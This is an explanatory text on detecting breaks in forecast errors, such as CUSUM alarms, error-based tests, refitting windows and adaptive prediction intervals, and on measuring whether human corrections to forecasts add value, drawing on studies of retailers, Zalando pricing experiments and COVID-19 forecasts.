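The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the simple rule and raises fewer false alarms. The simple rule is better only for big jumps. After a jump of three standard deviations, about half of all errors exceed its limit, so it needs two checks on average to detect the change, while the CUSUM needs 2.6. Bourazas notes that practitioners often run both, though they then get the false alarms of both.

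One false alarm in 465 weekly checks is about one every nine years, which a shop manager could easily tolerate. But a company that monitors 26,000 stable series every week can expect 26,000 / 465, or about 56 false alarms a week. For the chain with 300,000 forecasts, the figure is about 645. Raising *h* from 5 to 6 cuts the 56 weekly false alarms to about 20, but increases the average delay in catching a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 weeks to 12.4. That seems worthwhile unless two more weeks of bad orders are very expensive.

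The number of real alarms depends on how often conditions change. If each of the 26,000 series has a break once every ten years, about 50 breaks occur each week. Even if the rule eventually caught all of them, slightly more than half of the alarms would be false, and somebody would still have to decide which alarms to look at.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. In an example from Bourazas, a one-sided rule designed to raise a false alarm once every 200 checks raises one every 38 checks if each value has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. Raw sales are often correlated in this way, since good weeks tend to follow good weeks. A decent model has already removed most of this correlation from its forecast errors, which is a strong reason to monitor them instead of raw sales.

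### Testing the errors instead of the model

A system can also look for a break inside the model by fitting one version to the data before a suspected date and another to the data after it, then checking whether the two together fit much better than a single version. Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov (2025), in *Online detection of forecast model inadequacies using forecast errors*, argue that this is slow because the second version needs at least as many new observations as it has parameters. A model with a yearly pattern needs at least a full year of data from after the break. A test on the forecast errors only has to find a change in their average or spread, because the model should already have accounted for seasons and trends. Such a test also works with any forecasting method, including expert judgment.

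Their test is a close relative of the CUSUM. Let *ē* be the average error in a training period. After *n* new errors, the test computes

*Q*ₙ = (sum of the new errors) − *n* × *ē*

and raises an alarm if *Q* has moved too far from any of its earlier values. Subtracting *ē* means that a model with a small constant bias doesn't set off the alarm. A second version squares the errors first, so that it also reacts when they become more spread out.

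In the first of two real examples, Grundy and colleagues used the errors in Royal Mail's daily parcel forecasts for one delivery office in the second half of 2020. They did not have the parcel numbers or the forecasts. They wanted to detect the start of the Christmas peak, which varies between years and offices. They trained the test on the errors from July to October and began monitoring on 1 November. Both versions of the test raised an alarm on 2 December. There is no independent date for the start of the peak, so the example doesn't show how long the test took to detect it.

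The second, more informative example is the monthly share of English emergency admissions that involved gallstones. An earlier study had found a break in this series by looking back over the whole decade. The test on squared errors detected the break after two months and the test on plain errors after four. Testing within the model would have taken at least 24 months because of the yearly pattern. This is only one series, chosen because it had a clear break. In their main simulations, Grundy and colleagues compared their method with the same kind of test on raw data, and their method generally did better. The claim that it beats testing within the model therefore rests mostly on the minimum data that such testing needs. That argument is convincing for seasonal models but much weaker for a model with two parameters.

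### Models that hide a break from their monitor

When the office opened, sales rose by 40, but the lasting error was only 24 because the shop's formula gives the latest sales a weight of 0.4. According to Grundy and colleagues, the lasting error in models of this type is the size of the change multiplied by one minus that weight. The errors therefore show less of the change when a model gives more weight to recent data.

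Exponential smoothing closes a fixed share *a* of the gap after each observation, so it leaves no lasting error. After a shift of size *d*, the expected errors are *d*, *d*(1 − *a*), *d*(1 − *a*)² and so on. With a shift of one standard deviation and *a* = 0.2, the standardised errors average 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51, and then fall below the *k* of 0.5. Leaving noise aside, *S* rises to about 0.95 and then falls, staying far below the limit of 5. If the model hadn't adapted, *S* would have gained 0.5 every week and reached 5 in ten weeks.

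Grundy and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, since a model that has adapted is forecasting well again and needs no repair. That is true of next week's forecast, but the manager might still want to know that she has lost a tenth of her customers, and without an alarm nobody has a reason to ask why. A company could also keep a frozen copy of the model and monitor its errors. These would show the break clearly, though they would also set off alarms about changes the live model had already adapted to.

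A change in spread still shows in the forecast errors when a model adapts. If sales become more erratic around the same average, the squared errors grow at any level of smoothing. In one of Grundy and colleagues' simulated series, the test on squared errors detected such a change after seven observations.

### Working out what kind of change it is

An alarm gives no reason for the misses. Suppose a forecast stays fixed, there is no noise, and sales suddenly come in 40 below it. Four different events could produce the following errors:

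| Event | 1st error | 2nd error | 3rd error | 4th error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording error | −40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-off outlier | −40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step to a lower level | −40 | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| New downward trend | −40 | −80 | −120 | −160 |

The four are indistinguishable after one observation, and with noise they may still be indistinguishable after two. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20, a second error of −60 is equally likely under a step and a new trend, because it is one standard deviation from the error expected under each.

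A recording error and a genuine outlier produce the same forecast errors throughout, so somebody has to look outside the series, for example at the till receipts, to tell them apart. A wrong number should be replaced with the right one, but a real bad week contains useful information. If the road was closed that week and someone labels the week accordingly, the shop has its first example of how a closure affects sales.

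The pattern of errors also depends on the model. If next week's forecast copies this week's sales, an outlier gives errors of −40 and then +40, while a step gives −40 and then zero. A CUSUM alarm can also go off even when the average hasn't changed. In Bourazas's example, doubling the standard deviation alone makes the one-sided rule go off after about 15 checks instead of 200.

*A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2026) turns these patterns into a procedure. After the first large error, the forecaster adds a variable that equals 1 in that month and 0 in all others. This variable absorbs the error completely, so the bad month doesn't distort the rest of the model, and the next forecast continues the old trend. If the next error is small, the first was probably an outlier or a recording error, and the forecaster does nothing more. If the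 next error is even larger and has the same sign, the forecaster adds a second one-month variable and tests whether a step or a new trend can replace both.

The simulated series had 80 observations before a break in trend. When the change in growth per period was at least four times the standard deviation of the noise, one observation after the break was enough to detect it more than 90% of the time. Two were enough when the change was twice the standard deviation, and smaller breaks took four or five.

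Castle, Doornik and Hendry then tested the procedure on British inflation from 2021 to 2024, when a series of shocks pushed it above 9% and the Bank of England made large forecast errors. The procedure found four breaks in the trend of consumer prices. After the third, in spring 2022, its forecasts for up to 16 months ahead captured both the peak in inflation and the start of its decline, with a typical error of about half a percentage point, even though it estimated the trend from a single month. But the researchers already knew how inflation had turned out when they chose a straight-line trend for one break and a flattening one for the others, and when they judged from a graph that the second break had begun two months before the first large error. A forecaster in May 2022 might have chosen differently. The researchers also warn that if the large error comes from an outlier or a step, treating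 it as a new trend can make the forecasts worse.

### Refitting and choosing the window

The most common automatic repair is to re-estimate the model's numbers from newer data. If the shop's road closes for good and sales settle at 100, changing the 120 in the formula to 60 would correct the forecast, since 60 + 0.4 × 100 = 100. As shown earlier, refitting to the entire history corrects it very slowly.

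Refitting a model keeps its structure, which may be wrong. Zhu gives the example of the financial crisis. In 2007 and early 2008, many institutions updated the default rates in their models but kept assuming that spreading investments across many assets would protect them. In late 2008, the assets fell together. At the time, the early errors could have meant that the numbers needed updating or that the structure was wrong, and updating the numbers is always easier.

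Rebuilding the whole model every time isn't a safe choice either. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, a 2026 paper, simulated several kinds of disturbance and compared constant rebuilding with rules that rebuild only when triggered. No rule beat constant rebuilding when the level shifted. When the series contained only scattered outliers, the best trigger had a loss 8% to 11% lower than constant rebuilding, presumably because constant rebuilding fitted the model to the outliers. The right repair therefore depends on the kind of disturbance, which the latest data may not be enough to identify.

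Using less history speeds up refitting. The earlier example, with 100 weeks at 200 followed by ten weeks at 100, can be forecast with a simple average. One compromise between a long and a short window is to compute the average over every possible window, from the last week alone to the entire history, and then average the results. The right-hand column shows how much each method adds to the mean squared error when nothing has changed and the noise variance is 100.

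| Data used | Forecast ten weeks after the drop to 100 | Added error in calm periods |
|---|---|---|
| All 110 weeks | 191 | 0.9 |
| Average over all windows | 170 | 1.8 |
| Last 10 weeks | 100 | 10 |

Pooling the windows loses almost no accuracy in calm periods, but after a change it moves the forecast less than a third of the way to the new level. *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2011) compares these methods when the average jumps repeatedly at random times. For long series, the squared error caused by the jumps is proportional to *T*/3 if the forecaster uses all *T* observations, to *m*/3 for a window of the last *m*, and to 7*T*/54 for the average over all windows. Pooling therefore removes about 61% of this error compared with using the full history, and a single window does better than pooling if it covers less than 39% of that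 history. Exponential smoothing performed best. With a fixed set of breaks instead of recurring random ones, the methods had no clear ranking.

In their simulations and on real economic series, pooling often improved forecasts and did little harm when changes were small or rare. They also cite an earlier comparison by Clark and McCracken in which fixed short windows were consistently among the worst methods. Pooling is therefore the safer default for someone who doesn't know how often breaks occur, since choosing a short window assumes they are common.

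Eklund and colleagues also propose a way to respond to an alarm without immediately discarding the older data. The forecaster keeps using the old model until there is enough new data to fit a second one, and then blends the two. If the blending lasts ten weeks, the new model's weight rises by a tenth each week until it fully replaces the old one. This method doesn't affect the forecasts unless there is an alarm, but after a false alarm it gradually replaces a good model with one fitted to very little data.

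### Shifting the forecast by its recent error

A quicker repair is to add the model's latest error to its next forecast without changing the model. Suppose the road has been closed for some weeks and the shop's formula keeps giving 160 while sales are 100. The latest error is −60, so the corrected forecast is 160 − 60 = 100, which matches sales.

Economists have adjusted their models this way for decades, with some embarrassment. Castle, Doornik and Hendry recall that in the 1960s people called such adjustments "ad hoc factors" and even "con adjustments". Hendry once criticised a forecaster at a Federal Reserve meeting for using them, asking why anyone would adjust a good model. Advising a parliamentary committee on economic forecasting in 1991 changed his mind, and he later helped develop a theory of why the adjustments work after a break.

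In calm periods the shift makes forecasts less accurate, because the latest error is pure noise and the forecaster adds it to the next forecast. If the errors are independent with a variance of 100, the shifted forecast has an error variance of 200. Shifting by the average of the last four errors reduces this to 125, but the full correction then takes four weeks.

The shift can also correct for the same change twice. In the first week of the closure, the shop forecasts 200 and sells 100, an error of −100. The formula then lowers its forecast to 160. Subtracting the 100 as well gives 60, which is 40 too low. The corrected forecast doesn't reach 100 until the third week.

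### Known events as inputs

Adding a column for road closures does very little harm in calm periods, because it contains only zeros when the road is open. It leaves the rest of the formula unchanged and can change the forecast before any error appears. The timing of policy changes helped in this way with the Thai disease forecasts described earlier.

The weak point is the estimated effect. If the shop has seen only one closure, the estimate contains all the noise of that week, so the forecast for the next closure has twice the usual error variance even if both closures have the same true effect. With four past closures, the variance would be only a quarter higher than usual. Closures also differ, and data from a week of roadworks in August may not help much in predicting the effect of a burst water main in December. If the council cancels the work and nobody deletes the entry, the forecast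 will be wrong by the full estimated effect. Columns that vary every week, such as search interest, do add estimation error in calm periods. With 100 weeks of data and a noise variance of 100, each useless column adds about 1 to the mean squared error.

### Intervals that widen after a miss

A system that can't fix its forecast can at least report more uncertainty about it. Many forecasts come with a prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual value a stated share of the time, say 90%. Conformal prediction, one simple way to build this interval, collects the sizes of past errors, finds the value that 90% of them stay below, and extends the interval that far on either side of the forecast. This works as long as future errors resemble past ones, so a break makes the interval unreliable.

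Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, describe the standard fix, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021. Let *α* be the share of misses that the forecaster is willing to accept, here 0.1. The system uses a working value *α*ₜ to build each interval, and after each outcome it updates that value:

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − miss)

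where "miss" is 1 if the actual value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and *γ* sets the speed of adjustment. With *γ* = 0.05, a miss lowers *α*ₜ by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so one miss takes nine hits to undo.

Suppose the shop's past errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 20, and keep that list of errors fixed for simplicity. When the road closes for good, the intervals develop as follows:

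| Week of closure | *α*ₜ | Interval | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 200 ± 33 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 160 ± 38 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 160 ± 52 | 100 |
| 4 | −0.035 | unlimited | 100 |

After three misses in a row, *α*ₜ is below zero, and the only interval that satisfies the rule contains every possible number. That interval is certain to include the true value, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much bread to order. The centre of the interval is still 60 too high, and the system needs 27 hits to return to its normal setting.

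The method works better when conditions become more erratic than when they shift in one direction. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) points out that an extreme shift in the average error causes a miss every time, whereas a large increase in spread doesn't, because the errors remain centred on zero. When outcomes arrive late, the method also widens its intervals late.

The update rule has a mathematical guarantee. Summing the updates over *T* periods shows that the average of (*α* − miss) equals the total change in *α*ₜ divided by *γT*. Since *α*ₜ stays within or close to the range from 0 to 1, this average shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, and the long-run share of misses approaches 10% regardless of the data. The guarantee is looser over shorter periods. For one year of weekly forecasts with *γ* = 0.05 and a starting value of 0.1, it ensures only that the miss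 rate is at most about 16%.

A drawback is that the interval also reacts to chance in calm periods. After 20 hits in a row, *α*ₜ has risen to 0.2 and the shop's interval has narrowed from ±33 to ±26, although nothing about its customers has changed. The next week's sales now have a 20% chance of falling outside the interval. A smaller *γ* reduces these swings but slows the response to a real break.

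Jun and Ohn try to speed up recovery by changing the list of past errors. Normally the list keeps the errors the old model made at the time. Their method refits the model whenever a new observation arrives and recalculates all the errors in a recent window as if the new model had made the forecasts. In a simulation with one abrupt break and a 90% target, the usual method covered 95.5% of outcomes because its intervals stayed wide long after the break. Their method covered 90.5%, with intervals 30% narrower on average. Jun and Ohn report little or no loss in stable periods. But the method works only with models that allow a shortcut for the recalculation, needs more computing power than simple updating, and gives results that depend heavily on the length of the window.

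### Repairs that arrive after the damage

All these repairs except the column for known events work only after the forecast has been wrong. If the road closes for good, the shop's first error is −100, or five standard deviations, which raises the CUSUM for forecasts that are too high to 4.5, just below the limit. The alarm comes after the second week, when the shop has already bought bread for 160 unwanted sandwiches. A limit on single errors would have raised the alarm a week earlier, but still after the first 100. Businesses that order months ahead are worse off, because several more orders may already be on their way when the first error appears.

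A closure that lasts only one week is even harder for an automatic system to handle. When the road reopens, sales return to 200, but the formula forecasts 160 because it includes the previous week's sales of 100. If the system also shifts the forecast by its latest error, it orders bread for only 60, and the shortage grows from 40 to 140. The manager had read the council's notice, so she knew before either week began to cut the first order and leave the second at its normal level.

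## Measuring whether human corrections help

Correcting a forecast is easy when there is a notice about a road closure. Most corrections rest on weaker grounds, such as a hunch about the weather or a colleague's enthusiasm for a promotion, so someone has to check whether the corrected forecasts are more accurate than the originals.

The usual measure is forecast value added. For a single forecast, it is the size of the baseline's error minus the size of the corrected forecast's error. When the manager cut the forecast from 200 to 120 and the shop sold 100 sandwiches, the baseline missed by 100 and her forecast by 20, so the forecast value added was 80. A negative figure means the correction made the forecast less accurate. Some researchers subtract the other way round, which reverses the sign.

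### Keeping the record

To measure forecast value added, a company needs to do the following:

1. Save the baseline forecast before anyone can change it.
2. Save each corrected version, with the name of the person who made it and the reason.
3. When the actual value comes in, work out the size of each version's error.
4. Subtract each version's error from the error of the version before it, and average the results over many forecasts.
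5. Split the averages by the size of the correction, its direction and the reason for it.

A forecast often passes through several departments, and each can have its own score. *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added* (Doherty, 2024) describes an apple seller that sold eight apples in each of the last three months. The crudest forecast for next month is therefore eight, and the company's software predicts ten. Suppose marketing raises the forecast to 12, sales raises it to 13, and operations cuts it to 11 because a sorting machine will be out of service. If the company sells 11 apples, the five errors are 3, 1, 1, 2 and 0. The software reduced the error by 2, marketing left it unchanged, sales increased it by 1 and operations reduced it by 2. The comparison includes the crude forecast because some software is less accurate than that.

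A correction reduces the error only if it moves the forecast in the right direction and by less than twice the baseline's error. If the baseline is 200 and sales are 180, lowering the forecast to 165 reduces the error from 20 to 15. Lowering it to 150 is also a move in the right direction, but it increases the error to 30.

Forecasts that nobody corrects score zero, however wrong they are, so if the manager never reads the council's notice, her score doesn't drop. A company that wants to find missed corrections has to look separately at the largest errors among uncorrected forecasts.

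### Rare large gains and frequent small losses

Suppose a manager corrects all 52 weekly forecasts in a year. Her corrections increase the error by 1 unit in each of 50 ordinary weeks and reduce it by 40 units in each of two shock weeks. Over the year, they reduce the total error by 80 − 50 = 30 units, a mean improvement of about 0.6 units a week. But the median improvement is −1, and her corrections help in only two of the 52 weeks.

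In a year without a shock, she loses 52 units, and in a year with one shock she still has a net loss of 11. If each week has a 2-in-52 chance of a shock, independently of the others, about 13% of years have no shock and 27% have exactly one. Her corrections would therefore look harmful in about 40% of annual reviews, although they are worth having in the long run. It would take about 750 weeks, or 14 years, before she could expect her mean gain to be two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

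Measuring many products at once shortens the wait for enough shocks to judge whether corrections help, provided the shocks hit the products at different times. A pandemic hits them all together, so a chain with 3,000 products may still have only one shock to learn from. People whose corrections do harm can also use the rarity of shocks as an excuse, saying that the shock hasn't come yet. Reporting both the mean and the median effect on forecast error, with a list of the largest gains and losses, at least shows how much the result depends on a few weeks.

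Michael Gilliland, whose 2010 book popularised the measure, warned against drawing conclusions from a single period. Doherty goes further and objects that no amount of data can separate insight from luck. Marketing may raise the forecast for apples because of a new slogan, then get the credit when demand rises for an unrelated reason. Luck can explain the success of any one correction, but it mostly averages out over many. If a planner's corrections to unrelated products were no better than coin tosses, the chance that at least 60 out of 100 would help is about 3%. A record like that is decent evidence that the planner knows something, even if it can't confirm the reason for any particular change.

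### What planners' corrections did at four companies

The best-known measurements come from four companies based in Britain: a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products, a subsidiary of an American pharmaceutical firm and a national retailer. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, analysed more than 60,000 of the companies' forecasts and watched the meetings where managers approved changes. They report that planners adjusted 75% of forecasts on average, but that figure can only describe the three manufacturers. In the working paper behind the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), the share adjusted was 61% to 92% for the manufacturers and 8% to 14% for two groups of the retailer's products. Across all 66,068 forecasts, it was 19%.

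At the manufacturers, corrections lowered the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) by 3.6 percentage points. That modest average combines a large gain from downward corrections with a loss from upward ones. The working paper gives these figures for forecasts one month ahead, with the most extreme values trimmed from the means:

| Direction | Number | MAPE before | MAPE after | Median error before | Median error after |
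|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |

The upward corrections show the opposite pattern to those of the manager with her two shock weeks. They lowered the median error slightly, but a few very bad ones more than cancelled the benefit. MAPE also exaggerates the gap between upward and downward corrections, because it penalises forecasts that are too high more heavily than those that are too low. Downward corrections still do better on the median, but by much less.

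A ban on upward corrections would have raised the gain from 3.6 points to about 9, averaged over all 7,405 forecasts that the planners changed. Fildes and Goodwin say the gain would have been more than 20 points, but that figure covers only the downward corrections. They don't recommend a ban, since a company that runs promotions sometimes has to raise its forecasts.

Much of the damage came from corrections in the wrong direction, as when a planner raises a forecast from 600 to 650 and sales turn out to be 580. At the manufacturers, 34% of upward corrections went the wrong way, and these increased the percentage error by an average of 44 points. Another 32% went the right way but too far, which increased the error by an average of 8 points. The remaining third stopped short of the actual value and reduced the error by an average of 16 points. Downward corrections went the wrong way less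 often, 28% of the time, and these increased the error by an average of only 11 points.

When planners made an upward correction straight after one in the wrong direction, it was wrong again 43% of the time. If they had simply expected a promotion to take effect a month too early, the second correction should usually have been right. Fildes and Goodwin instead blame optimism, consistent with the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing.

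Larger corrections were also more likely to go in the right direction. Among upward corrections, 74% of the larger half did so, compared with 55% of the smaller half, which is little better than chance. For downward corrections, the figures were 79% and 63%. Planners may have to explain a large mistake to senior managers, so most probably make big changes only when they have solid information. Small changes are often tweaks, or a way of hedging when the information is doubtful. When Fildes and colleagues tested the effect of cancelling the smallest half of all corrections, they found no reliable improvement in accuracy. The main reason to leave out small corrections is therefore to save time.

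Planners also missed some corrections they should have made. The forecasts that the manufacturers' planners left alone had a MAPE of 60.5%, whereas copying the previous month's sales would have given 37.5%. The median error of these forecasts was only 13.6%, so a limited number of very inaccurate forecasts raised the average.

Nobody could split the results by the reason for each correction, because none of the four companies recorded those reasons effectively. Three of them had software with a place for notes, but when the researchers asked about past corrections, the planners couldn't explain them from their notes. In a separate survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they recorded why they changed a forecast.

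Upward corrections at the retailer raised its MAPE from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction. This was because planners were often estimating how much stock to hold rather than expected demand. If the software predicted sales of 500, they might enter 550 because that much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. This calculation is sensible when running out is costly, but the result should be higher than actual sales most of the time, and MAPE counts every such case as an error.

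The retailer still had a problem, because its planners called these numbers forecasts and had never decided what risk of running out was acceptable. Another manager could easily have mistaken the 550 for expected sales and added a safety margin to it. A company should record what each number is meant to estimate before it scores anyone, and keep the demand forecast separate from the stock decision.

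### Whether planners know something the software doesn't

A correction can improve a poor baseline forecast without adding new information. All four companies used fairly basic software, and none had tuned it properly; some planners fitted it to only the last six months of data. At the retailer, the forecasts that planners left alone had a MAPE of 19.3%, while copying the previous week's sales would have given 17.5%. Better software could have removed some of the errors that planners were correcting by hand.

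Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, applied the same analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Corrections typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products, though results varied between datasets. Upward corrections were again more likely to do harm, while downward ones typically helped, especially when they were large. The study found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative. Fildes and Goodwin (2024), in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, give a large error in the previous forecast as one example of what prompts a correction.

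Counting products, like taking the median in the 52-week example, ignores the size of the gains. Corrections could help just over half of products and still be very valuable if they prevented a few disasters. But that is less likely given the weak evidence that the planners had extra information, since preventing a disaster usually requires knowing something that isn't in the sales history. Statistically removing the habitual bias from the planners' forecasts did improve performance, so their corrections contained errors regular enough for a formula to predict.

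*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) uses the largest dataset and a more modern baseline. It covers 30 million forecasts that a machine-learning system made for a large European grocery retailer in 2019, one for each product, shop and day. Planners changed about 5% of them, or roughly 1.5 million. On average, these changes did not improve accuracy. Large increases were common and often inaccurate, while large cuts were rarer and generally better.

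Only half of the corrections improved the forecast, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from the researchers' university, KLU. Planners tended to adjust for weather or discounts that the system had already included. When they had information the system lacked, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, the chance of improvement rose above 70%. This is the best support in the sales data for treating a correction for a road closure differently from one based on a hunch, though the summary doesn't give the number of corrections based on such extra information.

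### Experiments that measured profit

A shop can't sell more than it ordered, so comparing forecasts with sales can make low forecasts look more accurate than they were. If the manager lowers a baseline of 200 to 120, orders bread for 120 and 180 people want a sandwich, the correction appears to have reduced the error by 80. Measured against what customers wanted, it increased the error by 40. Upward corrections don't gain the same false advantage, because extra bread doesn't create customers. Some of the advantage of downward corrections in these studies may come from this effect. How much depends on how often the companies ran out of stock, and manufacturers with plenty in reserve may rarely have done so.

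A company can avoid this problem by letting some corrections through, blocking others and comparing the resulting profits. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports such an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They increased it on products whose sales were still growing but reduced it on mature and declining ones. A growing product has a short sales history that quickly goes out of date, so one would expect a merchant's knowledge to help most with these products.

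*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two larger experiments run by the online fashion retailer Zalando, which employed three of the four researchers. Each week, Zalando's software forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 possible discounts, then picks the discounts predicted to maximise profit within certain limits. Category managers can override the result, but only to lower the price, and they set the same discount in all countries. Their overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and accounted for about 15% of revenue. The managers were correcting pricing decisions rather than forecasts. Because a lower price changes demand, no single sales figure could be used to score both the software's price and the manager's, so the company needed an experiment.

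To limit the risk, the first experiment covered only overrides that the software rated poorly. For each override, the software predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at its own, and the researchers selected the half in which the manager's price compared worst. These overrides covered nearly 33,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, the company blocked the overrides in randomly chosen groups of products and allowed them in the others, without telling the managers. The second experiment lasted 13 days, covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides regardless of how the software rated them.

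The table gives the effect of blocking, so a fall in profit means that the managers' overrides had been helping.

| Overrides blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: poorly rated half | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: better-rated half | −50% | −51% | −32% |
| Second experiment: poorly rated half | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |

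The 237% gain is less impressive than it looks because total profit with the overrides in place was small, as part of the sample would have made a loss. The second experiment did not clearly reproduce this gain. Its firmest result is that blocking the better-rated overrides cut profit on those products by about a third. A company that had looked only at the average effect would have found no significant change in profit and might have concluded that managers made no difference.

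Two weeks is a short time in fashion retail. Blocking the overrides left more clothes unsold, and the company may have had to discount them more heavily later. Using the software's own predictions to decide which overrides to trust is also a problem, because the rating depends on the same demand forecast that the manager is trying to correct. If tastes have suddenly changed and the forecast is out of date, the rating will be too, and the company may use it to block the overrides it most needs. Neither experiment tested whether this happens.

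### People and models during the COVID-19 pandemic

Nearly all of this evidence comes from fairly ordinary trading. The manufacturers' data run from 2003 to 2005, the grocer's data cover the last year before the pandemic, and Zalando's experiments lasted about two weeks each. Such studies would mostly record the small losses of the 50 ordinary weeks and could easily miss the two shocks. Epidemic forecasting tests human corrections under less stable conditions.

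In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) asked researchers and volunteers to predict weekly cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, from October 2020 to March 2021. They averaged these predictions and compared the result with an ensemble, which combined forecasts from about five models submitted by other research teams. Participants gave ranges as well as central estimates, so the score had to cover both.

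The weighted interval score penalises a range for being wide and for missing the actual value. For a 90% range, the penalty is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the actual value falls outside it. A range of 80 to 120 has a penalty of 40 if the value is 100, and 240 if it is 130. The full score combines the penalties for several ranges with the error of the central estimate. The table below sets the ensemble's score to 1. Lower is better, so 0.89 means that people did 11% better than the ensemble. The British figures come from *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up carried out in the summer of 2021. All forecasts are for two weeks ahead.

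| Study | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Poland | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| UK, scored on the numbers themselves | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| UK, scored on their logarithms | 0.91 | 0.97 |

In Germany and Poland, people were better than the ensemble at predicting cases and worse at predicting deaths. Cases can change direction quickly when governments or the public react to news, and a model may have no input for those reactions. Deaths follow cases by several weeks, so many of the deaths in the next two weeks will come from infections already recorded. Estimating them means applying the right delay and fatality rate, which people do badly by eye.

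In November 2020, German cases stopped rising and began to fall. Neither the human forecasters nor the models predicted the turn, and both overshot badly. Afterwards, the human forecasters adapted fastest and the ensemble slowest. Bosse and colleagues suggest that the forecasters may have known about the partial lockdown announced on 2 November and the stricter testing rules of 11 November. Human forecasters were also the quickest to adjust to the change of trend in Poland that month. They were therefore better than the models at recognising a change soon after it happened, but no better at predicting it.

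The human forecasters were also far too confident. Their 90% ranges contained the actual number of cases only 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% of the time four weeks ahead. The ensemble was overconfident too, but less so. Planning hospital capacity around the top of the human range would have been dangerous, even though the central estimates were good.

The UK results are less clear. Scoring the numbers themselves gives most weight to the weeks around the July peak, when everyone's forecasts were much too high and the ensemble's were somewhat lower than the crowd's. Scoring logarithms measures errors as ratios, so a forecast of half the true number counts equally in a quiet week and at the peak, and the weeks when the ensemble underestimated the rise get more weight. Plain numbers suit a hospital that needs to know how many beds it will be short of, while logarithms might suit an agency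 watching how fast an epidemic is growing. At four weeks ahead, the ensemble predicted cases better on both scales.

All these human forecasts came from small groups. The first study had a median of six forecasters for each prediction, and the only two people who took part every week were among its authors. The UK study had a median of 17 participants a week, but it covered only 13 weeks, and its official ensemble already included the crowd's forecast. Earlier American work only partly fits the pattern. As Bosse and colleagues recount, Farrow and colleagues found that people were more accurate than models on two ordinary flu seasons but less accurate on an outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that was largely new to the region. Unfamiliar conditions evidently don't guarantee that people will forecast better than models. McAndrew and colleagues found that people were about as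 accurate as models on COVID-19 cases and less accurate on deaths.

These comparisons don't measure forecast value added directly, because most participants made their own forecasts instead of correcting a model's. Two results come closer. In the German and Polish study, adding the crowd's forecasts to the ensemble improved its case forecasts at every horizon but mostly made its death forecasts worse. In the UK, participants could also adjust a model's estimate of the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, and software calculated cases and deaths from it. For cases two weeks ahead, the resulting forecasts scored 20% worse than the ensemble on the plain numbers and 7% better on logarithms. For deaths, they scored about twice as badly as the ensemble on either scale. Participants could preview the cases their estimate implied but not the deaths, so they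 had no chance to notice that the death forecasts looked wrong.

### When better accuracy is worth nothing

A more accurate forecast is valuable only if somebody acts differently because of it. Suppose the shop's bread comes in trays, each enough for 60 sandwiches. If the forecast is 200, the manager orders four trays, enough for 240. If she raises the forecast to 230 and sells 230, her forecast value added is 30, but she still orders four trays. A much smaller correction, from 235 to 245, would add a fifth tray.

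A correction can save money even when it makes the forecast less accurate. Suppose an unsold sandwich costs the shop £1, a missed sale loses it £3, and the manager can order any quantity. The baseline forecast is 190, she raises it to 215, and 200 customers come. Her forecast misses by 15 and the baseline by 10, so her forecast value added is −5. But ordering 190 would have lost £30 in missed sales, while ordering 215 wasted only £15 of sandwiches. The British retailer's planners may have been making good decisions of this kind while lowering their accuracy scores, but nobody had checked.

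In *Forecast Value Added*, Doherty (2023) concludes that companies should judge forecasts by money alone and largely stop collecting corrections from different departments. Doherty works for Lokad, a company that sells supply-chain software, and supports the point with a hypothetical forecast that is 40% more accurate but leaves the company with 75% less profit. Still, Doherty is right that greater accuracy does not always bring more profit, and the corrections themselves also cost money. The pharmaceutical company in Fildes and Goodwin's study held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. Gilliland himself asked whether an analyst who improves accuracy by one percentage point is worth a salary.

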